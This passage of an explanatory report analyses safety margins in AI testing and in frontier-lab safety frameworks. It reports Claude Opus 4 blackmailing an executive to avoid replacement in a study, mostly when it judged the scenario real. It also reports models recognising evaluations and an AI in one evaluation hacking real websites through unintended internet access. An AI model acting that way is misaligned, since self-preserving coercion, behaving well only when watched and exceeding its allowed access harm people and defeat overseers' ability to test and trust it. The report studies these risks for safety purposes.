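| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 98.4% | 98.4% |

Before safety training, the model scored 57.8% on reasoning and gave safe answers 38.3% of the time. Rewriting recovered about three quarters of the lost reasoning ability with DirectRefusal, which teaches short, blunt refusals, but only a fifth with STAR-1. With DirectRefusal, rewriting also made the model somewhat less safe, mainly on a set of disguised harmful requests, where safe answers fell from 98.8% to 91.2%.

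The model's reasoning got worse as the researchers added more safety examples in the original wording, yet as few as ten were enough to make it refuse effectively. Adding more examples as a precaution may therefore weaken a model's reasoning for little extra refusal. But the experiments used one small model, and the tests cut off its reasoning and answer at 5,000 tokens, so part of the measured loss could come from this limit.

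## Margins in pre-deployment testing and safety frameworks

None of these methods removes every violation, so before release a developer has to decide whether few enough remain. The main evidence comes from tests, which always cover far fewer requests than the model will receive in use.

### What a clean set of tests shows

Suppose a developer runs n independent tests and finds no violation. If the model broke its limit at a rate p, the chance of a clean result would be (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so the developer can say with 95% confidence that

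violation rate ≤ 3/n.

After 10,000 tests without a violation, the violation rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, or 300,000 violations in a billion uses. Lowering that bound to one expected violation in a billion uses would take 3 billion tests without a violation. The true rate may be much lower, but 10,000 tests are too few to establish that.

The calculation also assumes that test requests come from the same distribution as real ones. If the two differ by a total variation distance of at most ε, the bound becomes 3/n + ε. A shift of 1% raises the bound on violations in a billion uses from 300,000 to 10.3 million, and more tests of the same kind cannot bring it below 10 million. After about 300 tests, a shift of this size adds more to the bound than the limited number of tests does.

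A clean result means little if the testers would have missed a violation. If they notice only half of violations, the bound doubles to 6/n. For example, Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that in one of Anthropic's evaluations, the AI had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. The company noticed only in a later review, which it began after problems at OpenAI.

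### Forecasting from the worst queries

An ordinary test records only whether the model failed. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) instead measures each query's elicitation probability, the probability that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. If a query produces a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, the model will almost always pass a single test on it, but that rate suggests that a slightly worse query may exist.

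Let p(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches. Jones and colleagues assume that for large n it follows

−log p(n) = C n^(−k),

where C and k are positive constants. They fit the constants to the ten highest probabilities in the test set and then extend the curve to the number of queries expected in use.

For example, suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has at least one in 10,000. Then −log₁₀ p falls from 6 to 4, so it shrinks by a third each time n grows tenfold, and would be 2.67 for 10,000 queries and 1.78 for 100,000. The worst of 100,000 queries would therefore have an elicitation probability of about 1.7%, compared with 0.01% for the worst of 1,000.

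The researchers tested this with requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to predict the worst elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to predict the worst among 90,000.

The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If 72% of them were off by less than one order of magnitude, the other 28% must have been off by an average of at least 3.5, a factor of about 3,000. The method also underestimated the risk 34% of the time. A simpler method did so 72% of the time, but 34% is still too often for a developer to use the forecasts without a margin. Conformal prediction could set that margin from the ranked errors of past forecasts, if later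 forecasts resembled the past ones.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate but misses other wordings of the same instructions. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled at least 100 full answers to each query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted when the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

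Even when the worst-case probability of a harmful answer to a single query is low, the combined risk over many queries can be high. If each of 100,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is 63%. Jones and colleagues therefore also forecast this combined risk. With 1,000 test queries, their forecasts were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

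The forecasts extend at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test set, but going from 1,000 tests to a billion uses would require six. They also depend on the curve keeping its shape and the queries coming from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not study distribution shift, and they note that real attackers may adapt to the model. They suggest also applying the method to live traffic so that developers can update the forecast during deployment.

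### When the model recognizes the test

Tests can also fail because the model behaves differently during them. Lynch, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Misalignment*, placed Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company where it could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, but in 6.5% of the runs where it wrote that it was being tested. The researchers did not control what the model believed, so some other difference between the runs may explain part of the gap.

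Models can often tell a test from real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to judge whether transcripts came from tests or real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people.

Suppose a model always stays within its limit when it recognizes a test, and it recognizes 90% of them. Of 10,000 clean tests, only 1,000 are evidence of how it behaves in use, and the upper bound rises from 300,000 to 3 million violations in a billion uses. If it recognizes every test, the tests give no bound. The model has learned its limit on the wrong variable, like the robot that kept its distance from orange vests, and testing against a stricter limit would not reveal the fault.

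Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognize evaluations more often than the company believes. Mowshowitz objects to the report's view that such recognition only partly undermines its alignment tests. The models that testers most need to catch are the most likely to behave well when watched, so a clean result is weakest as evidence when a model is dangerous. Anthropic also relies on monitoring how its own employees use its models, which Mowshowitz considers valuable if the company does it properly.

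Developers can make tests harder to recognize by building them from real traffic. In a method OpenAI described in December 2025, a new model writes the next reply in past ChatGPT conversations stripped of identifying details. A million replays without a violation would lower the bound to 3,000 violations in a billion uses, if future requests resembled past ones. But the earlier replies in each conversation come from an older model, and a replay cannot show how the user would have reacted to the new one. Past conversations also include no uses of tools introduced later.

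### Margins written into rules

Because tests leave this much uncertainty, some safety rules call for developers to act before a model reaches a level considered dangerous. The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, companies that sign the code divide each serious risk into measurable tiers, mostly defined by what a model can do. They must include a safety margin when they decide whether the risk is acceptable.

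The margin has to account for three kinds of uncertainty:

- The source of the risk may change, for example if a model's capabilities improve after the assessment.
- The assessment may be wrong, for example because the testers did not bring out everything the model can do.
- The safeguards may fail, for example because someone gets around them or switches them off.

The law firm Gilbert + Tobin describes this as a duty to quantify the margin, but the Code gives no number or formula and requires only that the margin be appropriate for the risk. Two companies with the same test results could therefore choose very different margins and both claim to comply.

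Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, included a numerical safety margin. It was defined in effective compute, which is the computing power used in training, adjusted for more efficient algorithms. The company aimed to design tests that would raise an alarm at a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous, and to run them after every fourfold increase. Suppose the dangerous level is 60 units, so the alarm should sound at 10. A model tested at 9.9 units passes, and the next test comes at 39.6. That is almost four times the alarm level but still a third below the dangerous level, which leaves room for training to continue while the company completes the tests.

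This margin resembles constraint tightening, except that it covers the interval between tests instead of a disturbance. It works only if dangerous abilities grow smoothly with effective compute, the tests detect them, and the developer acts on the results. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's first policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level.

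The second version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model under existing safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. This left the size of the margin to judgement. Version 3.0 (2026) reorganized the policy around a safety roadmap and regular risk reports, with rules for external review.

The version in force since July 2026 has a numerical threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. As Cotra (2026) summarizes it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold is met when Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause. Including expected progress is the closest this threshold comes to a margin, because it allows the company to act before it measures the doubling. The summary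 does not give a figure for how confident Anthropic must be in that expectation.

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the safety margin comes from taking precautions until a danger can be ruled out, since waiting for proof of danger would leave no margin. A model reaches the framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity if, without human help, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal. While GPT-6 Astra was still in development, OpenAI reported that it could not rule out this level and had expanded its testing of safeguards and security accordingly. The margin from this approach grows with the company's uncertainty, but it also depends on how much evidence the company requires to rule out the danger.

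Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework began in 2024 with a plan to test models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning. The 2025 version uses an alert threshold, a test result indicating that a model may reach a critical capability before the next round of tests. The company can adjust the threshold if progress speeds up.

| Framework | Number it states | What it leaves to judgement |
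|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | None for the margin | Whether the margin is appropriate |
| Anthropic, 2023 | A sixfold buffer, with tests at every fourfold increase | Which test results correspond to the buffer |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Twice the earlier pace of progress | What pace to expect and how much is due to AI |
| OpenAI, 2025 | For self-improvement, a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Whether the evidence rules out the Critical level |
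| Google DeepMind, 2025 | None for the buffer | How early the alert should come |

The numbers in the two most recent Anthropic and OpenAI entries define the dangerous level itself. Only Anthropic's 2023 policy states how far below that level the company should act.

A margin also loses its meaning if the threshold can move. Anthropic's August report describes new wording for its thresholds on AI research and on biological and chemical weapons. Mowshowitz finds the first change acceptable but worries that the second covers only a model's ability to replace scarce human experts and so omits other routes to a weapon. Mowshowitz accepts that companies must sometimes relax a rule, because otherwise they would never dare to write a strict one, but objects to relaxing rules too easily, especially when a model is about to cross the threshold.

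### From no successes to no failures

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models can break into simulated company networks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt to compromise one such network, which had strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. The next model, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 completed runs, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results measure the models' capabilities rather than what the public can get them to do.

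Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, quotes AISI's chief executive as saying that the institute had expected the network to hold for much longer. The network had taken five months to build. A setup error made the test somewhat easier, but the change between models is too large to be due to chance. With 11 successes in 11 runs, the true success rate is at least 76% at 95% confidence.

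A test that counts only complete attacks gives little warning that a model is getting better at them, because the model will rarely complete one until it is very good at every step. For example, if an attack has 32 independent steps that must all succeed, a model that completes each step 90% of the time finishes the attack in 3% of runs. At 95% per step it finishes in 19%, and at 99% in 72%.

More gradual measures can give earlier warning. AISI's previous network attack test had 32 steps. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and AISI reported that it completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on security tasks of graded difficulty. Success rose from 14% to 63% on easy tasks and from 17% to 39% on hard ones, while neither model solved any in the top category.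 The rise was still sharp, but the older model already scored above zero on the easy and hard tasks, and the test left room to measure the next model.

How long a margin lasts also depends on how fast models improve. AISI tracks the length of the cybersecurity tasks that models can complete reliably, measured by how long the tasks take human experts. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, the institute estimated in November 2025 that this length doubled every 8 months. In February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months, and newer models then exceeded that projection too. If a dangerous level is two doublings away, the revision cuts the time a developer has to prepare the next safeguards from 16 months to about 9.

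### How close Anthropic came to its research threshold

Anthropic's estimate of research acceleration was close to the company's threshold. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI, had already criticized the evidence in Anthropic's February risk report, which relied partly on a survey of how staff used the model. The sample was small, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. The report had not shown that the risk was very low. METR agreed with that conclusion, but mainly because of evidence that appeared after the model's release.

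In August, the public version of the next report said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below 2, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but that they had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold.

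An estimate of 1.97 is 1.5% below the limit of 2, and nobody can measure research acceleration that precisely. METR later estimated the pace at about twice the earlier rate, and *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range as 1.3 to 3. The upper end is 1.5 times the central estimate. If the August figure was equally uncertain, the true value could have been almost 3, and Anthropic would have needed a central estimate of about 1.3 to be confident of staying below 2.

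Outsiders cannot fully check these estimates. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR's reviewers saw that evidence, so their judgement carries more weight than the public figures alone, but they acknowledged that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations.

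Measuring how much AI speeds up researchers, rather than overall progress, might have given earlier warning. Overall progress also depends on computing power, so AI can speed up researchers a lot before overall progress doubles. Cotra estimates that doubling it requires AI to speed up researchers' work by a factor of at least 4 to 9, and perhaps 10 by now. This estimate relies on a simple model in which labour and experiments matter equally, but informal reports from Anthropic staff give a similar figure of about 12. A company could set a warning threshold at, for example, a threefold speed-up of its researchers, which under this model would come well before overall progress doubled. METR had recommended in its review of the February report that Anthropic publish more leading indicators of progress.

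In early November, Anthropic wrote in its draft prospectus for investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, argued that it already had. On November 10, Anthropic declared in an amended filing that it had met the threshold, based on the progress it expected from future models and its overall pace. It explicitly did not rely on what it had observed from current models.

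The "expect" condition therefore partly worked, since a threshold that counted only observed progress would not yet have given Anthropic a reason to make the declaration. But if the July models had already crossed the threshold, as METR says they may have, the declaration came almost four months after the event it was supposed to anticipate.
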